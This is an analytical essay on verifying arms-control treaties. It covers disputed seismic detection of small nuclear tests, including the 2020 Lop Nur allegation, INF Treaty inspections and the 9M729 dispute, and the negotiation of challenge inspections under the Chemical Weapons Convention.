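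The 1997 false alarm concerned a very small event, which would have had a yield of about 50 tons if it had been an ordinary nuclear explosion. Some Pentagon officials had earlier described events near Novaya Zemlya in 1986, 1992 and 1995 as suspicious or unidentifiable, and seismologists now largely agree that those were small earthquakes too. Sykes was sure that the people responsible for the 1997 mistake misinformed senators in 1999, but he inferred this from the CIA's failure to correct its procedures and gave no direct evidence.

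In 1997 Russia came under suspicion because people were working at a test site and the ground shook nearby two days later. Russia was cleared because the tremor was under the open sea, and no one would prepare a bomb at a site on land and then bury it there. When both the work and the tremor are on land, seismologists have to rely on the shape of the signal, which may not be clear enough if the signal is very weak.

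### From "any" test to 500 tonnes

The monitoring system is planned to have 337 facilities, of which 307 had been certified by February 2026. It uses seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and samplers that detect radioactive particles and gases.

North Korea has given the network its best trial. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was the smallest and took place when the network was much less complete. This is strong evidence that the network detects unconcealed tests. It is much weaker evidence about hidden ones, because North Korea announced its tests. Helms's claim that North Korea could hide significant tests therefore remains untried, though there is no sign that it ever did so. In another case, the test-ban organisation rejected claims on social media that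 two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

Supporters of the treaty have overstated their case as well. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The same day Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). No network can do that, and in his next statement on the subject Floyd gave a detection limit of about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

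Floyd first described 500 tonnes as the smallest event the network could detect. Eleven days later he described it as the smallest the network could identify as consistent with a nuclear explosion. The second description is more accurate, since the network had recorded much smaller events. The difference between detecting and identifying an event probably also explains why his figure looks worse than the 0.1 kilotons (100 tons) that the National Academy of Sciences gave in 2002 as the detection threshold across much of the world.

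Analysts may be able to detect far smaller explosions near a known test site, because they can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests there. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cited a 2020 report by two experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought such comparisons might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less.

### A magnitude 2.75 signal near Lop Nur

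American suspicions of China are almost as old as the treaty. The day before the Senate vote in 1999, the Washington Times reported that China had held a small test that June. Twenty years later the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not allege a violation. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the department also complained in its 2020 report that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's access to data from seismic sensors on Chinese territory.

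On 6 February 2026, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the first direct accusation. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling, which means muffling the explosions in underground cavities. He also accused China of preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and, according to Zhou (2026), an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests.

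Christopher Yeaw, a nuclear scientist and assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February in a talk published as the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026). A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal from near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He thought the signal did not fit an earthquake at all, nor a mining blast, in which many charges go off in sequence.

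A reporter pointed out that DiNanno had spoken only of preparations for tests of hundreds of tons, and asked Yeaw how large the 2020 test had been. Yeaw answered that this was "impossible to tell", since the estimate depended on how well the cavity had muffled the explosion. China's state newspaper and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, soon missed this distinction and applied "hundreds of tons" to the 2020 test.

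Later that day Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both "far below" 500 tonnes. He added that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone. This answer was more cautious than his first, and better. A pair of tremors can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from earthquakes, according to Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but the positions Floyd published are about 60 kilometres apart. Either the two events were unrelated or, quite possibly, the signals were too weak to locate well.

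The most useful independent opinion came from NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests. It found the same signal and noted that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves. This is typical of explosions, because the sliding rock in an earthquake produces stronger shear waves. But some earthquakes show the same pattern, especially when there is only one good recording. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, said the foundation could not "really confirm or deny" that China had held a test (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

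Dando also estimated that the event, if it was an unmuffled nuclear explosion, had a yield of perhaps tens of tons. In a large cavity, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. If the signal matched that of an unmuffled 20-ton explosion, a decoupling factor of 20 would mean a yield of 400 tons, and a factor of 40 would mean 800. Liang reported a range of 20 to 40 for rock like that in which China carried out its earlier tests. The highest measured factor, 70, comes from salt.

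Seismologists can usually tell more from a stronger signal. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event close to Lop Nur produced ground waves about a hundred times as large as those of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared it with old recordings and found that it resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests.

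Satellite images did not help establish whether the 2020 event was a nuclear test. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but a test might have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace. They also wrote that Lop Nur suits muffled tests because it lies in a salt lake. This is doubtful because China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, and Sykes had noted in 2000 that western China lacks the water needed to wash large cavities out of salt.

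Rodgers and Bermudez found no event at the test site in public earthquake catalogues either, which is unsurprising. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimated that the monitoring system's own catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. He searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 for weak signals with shapes that matched those of known events, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the catalogue listed one event in the region for those three days.

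Kitov wrote without knowing the time of the alleged test, and no analyst had reviewed his candidates, so his search cannot settle whether a test took place, but it does show how common small tremors are in the region. Most of his candidates were in places already known for mining or earthquakes, and 20 of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to him that most were industrial blasts. The alleged test, at 9:18, falls within those hours. A weak signal near Lop Nur at that time of day is therefore poor evidence of a nuclear test unless its shape rules out an industrial blast or an earthquake. Yeaw believes it does, but NORSAR does not think one good recording is enough.

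Secret intelligence might settle the matter. Tong Zhao, who studies the Chinese nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that he took the allegation seriously, partly because such intelligence may exist and partly because China has dug at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur and expanded the facilities there. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether there was evidence beyond the seismic data. Six days later he presented what he called new, declassified details in Geneva, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In October Kimball still described the available seismic data as inconclusive and said that no independent party had confirmed the accusation.

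An inspection soon after the event might have helped. The treaty provides for inspections, but the United States and China have both helped keep it from entering into force, so neither can use them to prove an accusation or clear itself.

### The tunnel experiment of September 2026

By late summer the allegation was shaping American policy. In August Yeaw argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American tests (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had been quietly talking with China about its nuclear arsenal amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026).

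On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions, "the type of test" it said China had conducted in 2020. The team used seismometers and sensors for low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and took samples to look for radioactive tracers placed with the explosives. Singh (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, that China had called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

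The tracers may be the most interesting part, because muffling an explosion weakens its ground waves but does not keep gas in. In 1993 the United States set off a kiloton of chemical explosives underground in Nevada with two chemical tracers. Sykes reported that both reached the surface along faults and remained detectable for months. If the new measurements show which traces a muffled explosion leaves, they could help identify a future test. The measurements cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020 unless someone recorded the same kinds of traces at the time, and the announcement contained no results. It is also fair to ask how the government could be so certain about a decoupled test in February if it still needed to learn to recognise one in September. Rodgers and Bermudez suggested that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may already have given analysts a better idea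 of what to look for.

### "Intolerable disadvantage", 1999 and 2026

At the Hudson Institute, Yeaw quoted Paul Robinson, who as director of the Sandia weapons laboratory had told a Senate hearing in 1999 that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the detection threshold, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage". "I love that quote," Yeaw said, "because that's exactly what's happening." He thought the treaty becomes "a fig leaf" without an ability to detect the smallest tests.

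Yeaw said that what Robinson had described as a possibility was happening. The range of tests in question has also shrunk. When Robinson spoke, the official American goal was to identify secret tests of a few kilotons, and Lott warned that same month of hidden tests of 70 kilotons. Yeaw was describing a test of unknown size, which Dando estimated could hardly have exceeded a kiloton even in a large cavity.

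The allegation counts against the old claim about large tests. If it is true, a Kazakh station detected a test that China had tried to muffle. Seismologists' measurements in Nevada and Kazakhstan imply that Lott's 70-kiloton test, muffled to look like one kiloton, would have produced waves about 15 to 50 times as large as those from Lop Nur, giving analysts much more to work with than one clear recording.

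So the dispute is now about what a country can learn from very small tests. The table combines the National Research Council's 2012 judgement, as Liang summarised it, with what the physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate in 1999 about larger yields. The last column draws on the reviews of muffled testing.

| Yield | What a tester might gain | Could the test stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | Safety checks, some checks of computer models and simple fission designs | Yes, from seismometers |
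| Up to 100 tons | Safety tests, low-yield fission weapons | Often, and hard to identify if detected |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved and more compact fission weapons | Possibly, if muffled |
| About 5 kilotons | A fission weapon that a new nuclear state might want | Not reliably |
| Above 10 kilotons | Confidence in a hydrogen bomb | No, in the general view of experts |

Garwin acknowledged that nobody could be certain a country had not tested between zero and 10 kilotons, but he considered such tests of "minimal" use to a weapons programme. The 2012 judgement gives the sceptics somewhat more support, since it lists real gains from tests below one kiloton. Yeaw pointed to smaller, battlefield weapons, and the Pentagon believes that China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons. A test of a few hundred tons could be more useful to a country that wants such weapons than to a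 designer of hydrogen bombs.

When the moderator at the Hudson Institute asked Yeaw what China would gain from such tests, he said there were advantages but he could not go into much detail. He later told a reporter that "we don't know what the Chinese are getting out of this". He argued that countries do not take such risks without expecting a significant gain. His argument assumes that China did test and meant to produce a nuclear yield. Rodgers and Bermudez thought an accident was also possible, because American safety tests in the 1950s sometimes produced unintended yields, in one case 500 tons.

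Brumfiel asked Yeaw why the United States, which has conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests to China's 45, should respond with tests of its own. The imbalance supports part of Yeaw's case, since a country with few past tests probably learns more from each new one. But it also suggests that a return to testing would favor China, which could then test openly and at larger yields. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has argued that his department's experiments without nuclear yield are sufficient.

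Lott and Helms's claims about large hidden tests were overstated in 1999, and later evidence has weakened them further. Woolsey's claim that zero yield cannot be verified has held up, and Floyd's assurance of October 2025 was wrong on this point. The public evidence does not prove the accusation against China, but the available data could not have cleared China either. A government that worries only about tests above a kiloton or two therefore has good reason to trust the monitoring, but one that will not tolerate any secret chain reaction will find the treaty unverifiable, however good the instruments are.

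Some proposals for resolving the dispute would change the rules to suit what can be monitored. Rodgers and Bermudez suggested that, if Washington insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. That would legalise the kind of test that Yeaw calls intolerable when only one side conducts it. Rodgers and Bermudez would prefer that the powers agree on a definition of a nuclear test and visit each other's sites. Kimball also wants voluntary measures at the sites. His association and others first proposed these in 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature. Asked whether something like the joint experiment of 1988 could resolve the dispute with China, Yeaw agreed that talks might include "some means of verification".

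## The belief that Moscow would never admit inspectors

Before 1986, most Western officials assumed that the Soviet Union would never let foreign inspectors near its weapons. Visits to nuclear test sites, which Kimball and others now recommend, would have seemed hopeless to them. By the summer of 1988, their assumption had proved wrong.

### Why the forecast seemed safe

Soviet behaviour had given this belief plenty of support. Khrushchev had offered a few inspections a year and then withdrawn the offer, and the missile agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites for verification. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, admitted that distrust had grown into "a stable bias against on-site inspection". They attributed this bias to Soviet weakness. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side's aircraft could photograph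 the other's territory. Moscow refused because the United States had far more nuclear weapons and the photographs would have helped it aim them.

Moscow's fear that Open Skies would help the United States find targets was reasonable. SIPRI found from government documents that American planners lacked confidence in a first strike mainly because they had poor information about targets. The same documents show that American leaders sincerely feared a Soviet surprise attack, so Open Skies could have both reassured them and helped them find targets.

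Moscow wanted agreement on disarmament before any discussion of inspection. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to quarrelling over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. An American might have answered that there was no point in agreeing to disarm without a way to verify it. Kokeyev and Androsov thought Soviet caution made sense until the country caught up with the United States in nuclear arms, around 1970, but was outdated after that.

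The claim that Moscow would never admit inspectors was stronger than the evidence supported. SIPRI objected to the "disturbingly common" assertion by American officials that the Soviets had never been willing even to discuss on-site inspection. In one count of verification proposals, 6 of 9 from the Soviet Union included some intrusive monitoring, compared with 20 of 22 from the United States. Some of the Soviet proposals were part of plans for complete disarmament that nobody expected to succeed. But in 1976 Moscow signed the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which gave the other side access to explosion sites. A Soviet draft treaty of 1928 had already provided for international inspections where there was good reason to suspect a violation, while American diplomats of that period had instructions that the United States would not tolerate foreign inspectors.

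### Demands that counted on a refusal

If Moscow was sure to refuse inspectors, a Western government could demand them to block an agreement it didn't want and leave the Soviet side with the blame. Kokeyev and Androsov accused Western governments of doing this, though they granted that some Western demands came from a genuine wish for verifiable agreements.

The most direct American testimony comes from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the SALT talks, which began in 1969. Smith wrote that President Nixon had told the delegation to call for on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on MIRVs, missile warheads that can each strike a separate target. Smith was guessing at Nixon's motive when he wrote that the president "must have known" that Moscow was very unlikely to accept inspection.

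Such tactics depended on the Soviets continuing to refuse. As late as 1985, SIPRI saw little hope for anything like Open Skies. A Soviet military journal had just called Western proposals for more openness, made at a security conference in Stockholm, "legitimized espionage".

### Stockholm, September 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985, announced in January 1986 that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection of disarmament and was ready to discuss any additional measures. The Stockholm conference, which had made little progress in more than two years, ended that September with an agreement among 35 states on military manoeuvres in Europe.

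The agreement required states to announce manoeuvres involving 13,000 or more troops 42 days in advance and to admit observers to those with more than 17,000. A state that suspected unannounced activity could demand an inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of its forces deep inside its territory. The chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, said he was "very proud" that his country had led in making concessions.

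The concession was limited. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, and NATO did not get the yearly exchange of data on military units that it wanted. The inspections also covered troops and tanks, not nuclear missiles or the factories that made them. According to Lundin, a Swedish diplomat, they mattered mainly as a breakthrough in principle, and military establishments in several countries, "not only in Moscow", had resisted them.

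### An offer that surprised Washington

Missiles were a harder case. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach Western Europe. NATO responded by deploying American missiles there and offering talks on limiting both. By early 1987 the two sides were discussing a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF, that would leave each with 100 such warheads outside Europe.

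That March the United States proposed a verification package that the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* called probably the most sweeping ever submitted in arms negotiations. Each side would station officials permanently on the other's territory and could send inspectors to suspect sites. The National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from both governments, reports that Soviet acceptance of inspection at "any time and place" surprised the Americans. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than Washington was prepared for.

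The American and Soviet draft treaties were each stricter in some respects. Kokeyev and Androsov recalled that the American draft exempted test ranges and let inspectors check only the perimeters and exits of the facilities it covered, which Soviet negotiators considered too weak. But only the American draft allowed inspection of any facility where one side suspected the other of making or storing banned missiles.

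### Soviet inspectors in American factories

Once Moscow seemed likely to agree, American officials had to consider what the same rules would mean at home. In August 1987 Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying some allies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987), the plans under discussion included inspections at two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed in each country. Carlucci said parts of the intelligence community wanted "some exemptions".

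Later that month the American negotiators reduced their demand. They now wanted challenge inspections at only a few facilities, along with exchanges of data and regular visits to missile sites. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared the Soviets might accept it. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". The United States later reduced its demands in a similar way in the talks on chemical weapons.

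The administration gave a different reason. Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles worldwide, so there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. This argument has some merit. If each side had kept 100 warheads, it would also have kept factories, training centres and test ranges, and inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. Under a total ban, any missile they found would be a violation. But either side could still hide a stockpile under a total ban, and that danger was the reason for visiting suspect sites.

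Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, was franker a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. In a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he acknowledged that the Soviets might be able to hide a missile. He said that only inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal could offer hope of a guarantee against that, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was "not in our own interests".

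Time reported that some hard-liners, whom it did not name, saw the American demand for inspections as a way to force a Soviet rejection. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association said that nobody had thought seriously about how Soviet inspections would affect the United States. His remark and the surprise in Washington suggest that officials had not prepared for Moscow to accept, but they do not prove that officials wanted it to refuse.

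Richard Perle, a leading sceptic of arms control who had recently left the Pentagon, described his general approach in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle* (1987). He thought agreements that served both countries were possible, but said "we'll never know whether that's true unless we put propositions to them" and stand firm. He was discussing the talks of the 1970s, so the interview is weak evidence of his motives in 1987. The charge is plausible but unproven for some of Reagan's officials, and it does not fit Reagan himself, who badly wanted a treaty.

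### What the inspectors could see

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988, and inspections began a month later. The Joint Verification Experiment took place the same summer.

In the first 60 days, teams from each side checked the other's declaration of what it had and where. According to an official American history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. Together the inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. An inspection team named the site it wanted to inspect only after arriving in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to take the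 team there. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard officer who interpreted for the American teams, was surprised that the Soviets "went out of their way to show us everything".

A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that, because of this similarity, up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant for as long as 13 years. They could not enter it, but they could patrol its perimeter and stop, measure and scan any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened.

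The United States had no factory in the same position as Votkinsk, but to reciprocate it opened a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its Pershing II missiles, to Soviet monitors. The first 21 arrived on 2 July 1988, the day the first Americans reached Votkinsk.

In total, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The forecast that Moscow would never admit inspectors was a fair reading of Soviet policy before 1985, but "never" was too strong, and the forecast failed after the leadership changed.

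Sceptics now argued that the inspectors would be looking in the wrong places. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American inspection agency, agreed that the treaty did not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. In remarks published by the National Academies, he said he could inspect only the 133 locations on the agreed list. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called inspection "oversold". It argued that Reagan had spent years telling the public that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so he needed inspectors to make his own treaty look better.

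The dispute was over how many SS-20s existed. Moscow declared 650. According to a newspaper report in the CIA's file, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200, while the CIA and the State Department had expected 550 to 600 and then raised their figure to 700. Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviets of hiding as many as 300. Nitze and Carlucci replied that a hidden force would soon lose its military value, because the Soviets could not test the missiles or train crews without a serious risk of detection.

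No hidden Soviet force of SS-20s has come to light since. In 1990, however, East Germany disclosed that it had a few SS-23s, shorter-range missiles banned by the treaty, which the Soviet Union had supplied before signing it. They did not change the military balance, but inspectors, who could visit only declared sites, had not found them.

### Cruise missiles at sea

In the next negotiations, which led to the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, the two governments partly switched roles. Moscow wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and to use inspections as one way of verifying the limit. American officials answered that nobody could verify it. The missiles were small, and nuclear and conventional versions looked alike. Inspections on board would also have undermined the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. Kokeyev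 and Androsov remarked that some of the governments that had once insisted on inspection were now trying to exclude certain weapons from it.

In July 1989 Thomas Cochran and other American scientists joined Soviet colleagues on the Black Sea to test whether instruments could detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. The Soviet navy provided a cruiser, the *Slava*, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile on board, and the instruments detected the warhead. This disproved the strongest version of the American claim, that nobody could tell whether a missile on a ship was nuclear. But the test involved a single warhead in a known place on a ship with a cooperative crew. Verifying a limit would have meant accounting for whole fleets and for missiles stored on land.

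The two governments never tried to build such a system. Alongside START, each promised to declare every year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to deploy at sea, and to keep that number at or below 880. These were political declarations outside the treaty, and no inspectors checked them. A few months later Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would remove such missiles from their ships. The claim that a numerical limit could not be verified therefore remained largely untested.

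### The 9M729

INF inspections ended in 2001, after the agreed 13 years. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to watch the other's missiles. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia at first denied having such a missile, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was under 500 kilometres. In January 2019, at an event near Moscow, Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container. American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not prove how far the missile could fly.

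Baker counts the INF verification system among the strongest and says that such systems caught violations, including the development of a banned type of missile. If that missile is the 9M729, American intelligence deserves the credit, since the inspectors had left years before. Relying on intelligence also made the case harder to argue in public, because Washington kept much of its evidence secret. But its allies were convinced, and in December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation.

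Detection did not bring Russia back into compliance. Washington spent years pressing Moscow to give up the missile, while Russia made accusations of its own, notably about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, judged that the United States was close to violating the treaty, if it had not already done so. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. His administration also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

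The monitoring succeeded by the old standard of adequate verification, since Washington had at least five years' warning, its allies' support and a free choice of response. The warning also let NATO prepare. An opponent of the treaty therefore went too far in claiming during the ratification debate, in an article that the CIA kept with Nitze's speech, that "without effective compliance, even the best verification is meaningless". But the response that Washington finally chose also freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked.

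## Inspecting the chemical industry and chemical weapons

In the missile talks of 1987, the United States demanded inspections almost anywhere and then dropped the demand. It reversed itself more slowly in the negotiations on chemical weapons, asking for unlimited inspection in 1984 and giving up the idea by 1991. Those negotiations produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to private factories as well as military depots, an arrangement many experts had considered unworkable.

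### Ordinary factories and ingredients

Chemical weapons production can be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, or a long-range missile, which needs a launcher that satellites can photograph. A plant that makes nerve agents can look like one that makes pesticides, and the two may buy some of the same ingredients. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argued that these chemicals would stay on the market because peaceful industries need them, and that inspectors could never catch a government determined to hide its work. The world also had tens of thousands of chemical plants, far more than any inspectorate could watch.

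Some poisons are ordinary industrial goods. Chlorine, a weapon in the First World War, is also used to treat drinking water. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one if somebody intends to use it to kill or injure. This closes a legal gap but makes verification harder, because inspectors who find a chemical must still infer what it is for. If they treated every drum of a suspicious ingredient as evidence of a weapon, they would raise false alarms worldwide.

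An army needs many tonnes of gas to use it across a battlefield, but an attack on a town or an underground train takes far less. A hidden stock too small to matter in a war between major powers could therefore still kill hundreds of people.

Companies feared that foreign inspectors might learn how their plants worked and pass trade secrets to competitors. In the United States, inspections also raised a legal problem because the Constitution restricts searches of private property. *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, by the lawyer Burrus Carnahan, listed both among the issues that negotiators had left unresolved.

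### From "anytime, anywhere" to something less

George Bush, then vice-president, presented an American draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1984. It gave inspectors the right to visit suspect sites at short notice, which became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The original wording covered only sites that a government owned or controlled, which would have opened the entire Soviet chemical industry to inspection but exempted most American companies. Washington later widened the wording.

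The draft became the basis of the treaty text, but according to Covington, a US Army colonel, the talks then stagnated for years. The 39 states at the conference disagreed over whether a country could keep some chemical weapons as a deterrent, whether it could retaliate with them, and how far the right to inspect a suspected violator should go.

In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. American officials then worried about their own secret sites, as they had in the missile talks, including sites that had nothing to do with chemicals. In 1990, after a long review, the administration still had no detailed position on how such inspections should work.

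The Gulf War of 1991, in which American troops faced an Iraqi army known to have used gas, made a treaty more urgent. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) that May, President Bush said the war had renewed his conviction that the weapons must be banned everywhere. He promised that the United States would destroy its whole stockpile under the treaty and would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. In July the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed weaker rules for challenge inspections. The challenged state could negotiate over the area to be inspected, delay entry and restrict what the inspectors saw. In September the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, still listed how to conduct challenge inspections as an unresolved issue.

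Critics had reason to complain about the US retreat from "any time, anywhere" inspections, but it gave up less than they implied, because the United States itself was unwilling to accept such inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the retreat a unilateral concession that had put the talks on the "fast track". The retreat probably did speed up the talks, since several other governments also had secrets to protect.

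The conference completed the treaty on 3 September 1992, after about 25 years of negotiation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that 130 countries signed it in January 1993.

### Practice inspections and managed access

Britain had meanwhile started to test whether inspectors could check a secret site without learning its secrets. Hansard (1989) records that William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, presented the first results in Geneva in June 1989. By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years. According to Hansard (1990), a defence minister told Parliament that the aim was to show that Britain was complying while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists British reports from 1991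 on two joint exercises with Germany and on practice inspections at civil chemical plants.

These exercises helped shape what the convention calls managed access, in which inspectors see enough to check a particular fact while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment or switch off computer screens. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

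The host may also ask the inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors then choose at random. Suppose a site has 50 buildings and they choose 10. If the evidence is in a single building, they have a one-in-five chance of picking it. If five buildings contain traces, their chance of picking at least one of them is about 69 per cent. Managed access is therefore better at detecting a large operation than a small one. A host that restricts the inspectors heavily will also find it harder to show that it is innocent.

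At a workshop recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (ed. Tucker, 2002), John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the lessons of the exercises. He said that owners who prepared carefully could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Inspectors did best when they followed a plant's paperwork and asked its staff to explain anything that didn't fit. Hosts gained trust by being open wherever there was nothing secret, but if they seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that they were being steered.

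This is good evidence that managed access can protect secrets, but weaker evidence that it catches cheating, because the British hosts were not hiding any chemical weapons for the inspectors to find. Tucker noted that practice teams usually had about ten inspectors, while a large military or chemical site might need many more.

Large chemical companies came to support the treaty, and American ones helped work out the inspection rules. According to openDemocracy, the industry accepted the inconvenience of inspections so that it could show it was not making weapons. American companies also had a commercial motive, because they stood to lose exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, an idea the US government itself had promoted.

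### Three former defence secretaries

The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. On 8 April Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the treaty, opened a final round of hearings with three former defence secretaries. Their testimony is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

James Schlesinger told the committee that the use of poison gas "is readily detectable; manufacture is not". He cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve agent in 1995, as proof that a group could make a dangerous amount in a very small space. He also expected challenge inspections to expose American companies to industrial espionage on a new scale. Stopping an inspection would take a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, the member governments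 that supervise its work, which he thought unlikely.

Caspar Weinberger objected that inspectors could enter thousands of American factories with powers that even US tax officials lacked. He also predicted that Russia and China would use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to block any enforcement against themselves. Donald Rumsfeld said he had never met "a single, knowledgeable person" who believed the treaty was verifiable. He warned that inspectors would be free to search New Zealand and the Netherlands but not North Korea, Libya or Iraq. He also cited press reports that Russia had developed new nerve agents designed to be almost impossible to discover.

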